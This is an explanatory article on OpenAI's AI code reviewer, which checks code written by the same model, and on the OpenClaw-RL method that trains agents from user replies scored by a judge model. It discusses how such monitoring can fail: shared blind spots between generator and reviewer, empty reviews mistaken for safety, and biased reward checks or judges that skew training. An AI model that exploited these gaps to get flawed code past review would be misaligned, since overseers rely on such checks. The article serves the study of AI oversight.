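OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it automatically checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they put precision (the share of comments that are right) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer catches) because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and it then catches no bugs.

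A comment is worth making if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 30 − 5 − 7.5 = 17.5 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 5 minutes. A reviewer that only makes comments expected to save time will withhold the second kind, leaving about twenty real bugs unmentioned for every hundred comments withheld. Some comments aren't worth making even when the reviewer is certain they are correct. If a typo would waste only four minutes later on, pointing it out loses a minute, because checking the comment takes five.

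Earlier automated code reviewers usually saw only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. In a human evaluation on open-source projects, GPT-5 found many serious problems with this limited context but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further. Trębacz and colleagues credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but say CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment.

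Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure isn't the same as precision, because an engineer may ignore a correct but minor comment, or accept a false one without checking it, especially since Codex often helps with the change. Over 80% of the reactions to comments are positive, but this covers only people who chose to react. Neither number measures the bugs that the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix. That would be better evidence, but OpenAI gives no figure.

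The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so they might share blind spots. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The seven-point gap is hard to interpret, because people may give Codex different tasks and treat its code differently.

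Another test supports the same conclusion, though. The researchers took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the new reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. At every amount, it caught more of the problems in human-written code than in Codex's code, and reducing the computation lowered its catch rate more on Codex's code. The test can't include bugs that the earlier reviewer also missed, and a shared blind spot would do the most damage among those bugs.

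OpenAI designs its training checks differently from its deployed reviewer. When automated checks supply the reward for a code generator, Trębacz and colleagues want them to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive. These checks can also use privileged information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer has to guess what the author intended. The post calls the checks reward models, which implies that the generator receives scores. It doesn't describe training the generator on the reviewer's comments.

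Over-sensitivity does more harm when the false alarms are consistent than when they are random. If a check rejects one correct program in ten at random, correct programs will still score higher on average than wrong ones. If the check always rejects a harmless way of handling errors, the generator will learn to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard on such a signal could become overly cautious or stylized.

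People decide whether to act on each of the reviewer's comments, and the problems they confirm serve as its test set. OpenAI warns that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. This mistake is more serious when the reviewer withholds uncertain comments, because an empty review can mean either that it found nothing or that its findings were too uncertain to report.

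### Learning from what the user says next

None of these accounts describes a learner that trains on the words of a critique. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does give the learner the words, but it is a research system tested on small models. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, it comes from Princeton researchers with no direct connection to the team behind OpenClaw, the open-source agent it builds on.

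After an agent acts, it receives a result, such as a user's reply or a tool's output. A judge model reads the action and the result, then votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the score. The judge also checks the result for a useful correction, such as "the 20% came off the original price", and rewrites any it finds as a short hint. It writes no hint for a reply like "Thanks, looks good", which contains no correction.

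The learner is trained on the score in the usual way and on the hint by self-distillation, with the hint in the teacher's prompt. The two losses have equal weight by default. Some hints change the probabilities so much that training becomes unstable, so Wang and colleagues cap the change in each token's log-probability. In the earlier example, where the log-probability of "1.2" fell by about 1.8, a cap of 1 would limit the fall to 1.

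The developers also have the judge write several hints and choose the one that least changes the learner's most likely next tokens. This keeps training stable, but it may favour hints that ask for small changes over those that ask for a new approach.

The main tests used Qwen3-4B as both learner and judge, and a larger Qwen model played three users. A student wanted homework answers without the formatting typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply met a user's wishes three times in a row. The memory systems store information about the user instead of changing the weights.

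| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to the scores reduced the number of sessions by more than a quarter in both cases. Hints alone worked slowly, probably because many replies contain no correction. The full method was no faster than the memory systems when each user had a separate model, so the argument for changing the weights depends on the shared model.

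In a further test with a 32-billion-parameter learner, selected hints helped but randomly chosen ones did not. The learner took 15.8 sessions with scores alone, about 12.5 with selected hints added, and 16.1 with random hints added. The preferences were also very easy to learn. A grading response counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it contained a phrase such as "well done!".

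Wang and colleagues also trained agents to use terminals, graphical interfaces and other tools, and to fix software. Adding the judge's scores for individual steps to the reward for the final outcome raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool use and from 0.31 to 0.33 on graphical interfaces, though the graphical interface result comes from tasks the agent had trained on. In separate experiments on mathematics problems, combining hints with scores worked better than scores alone, but the judge saw the correct answer and was told not to give away the solution.

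In real use, the human feedback would be whatever users write. The judge interprets their replies and votes based on whether they seem satisfied. If a user insisted that the shirt had cost $48, the judge might mark the correct answer of $50 as a failure and turn the user's mistake into a hint.
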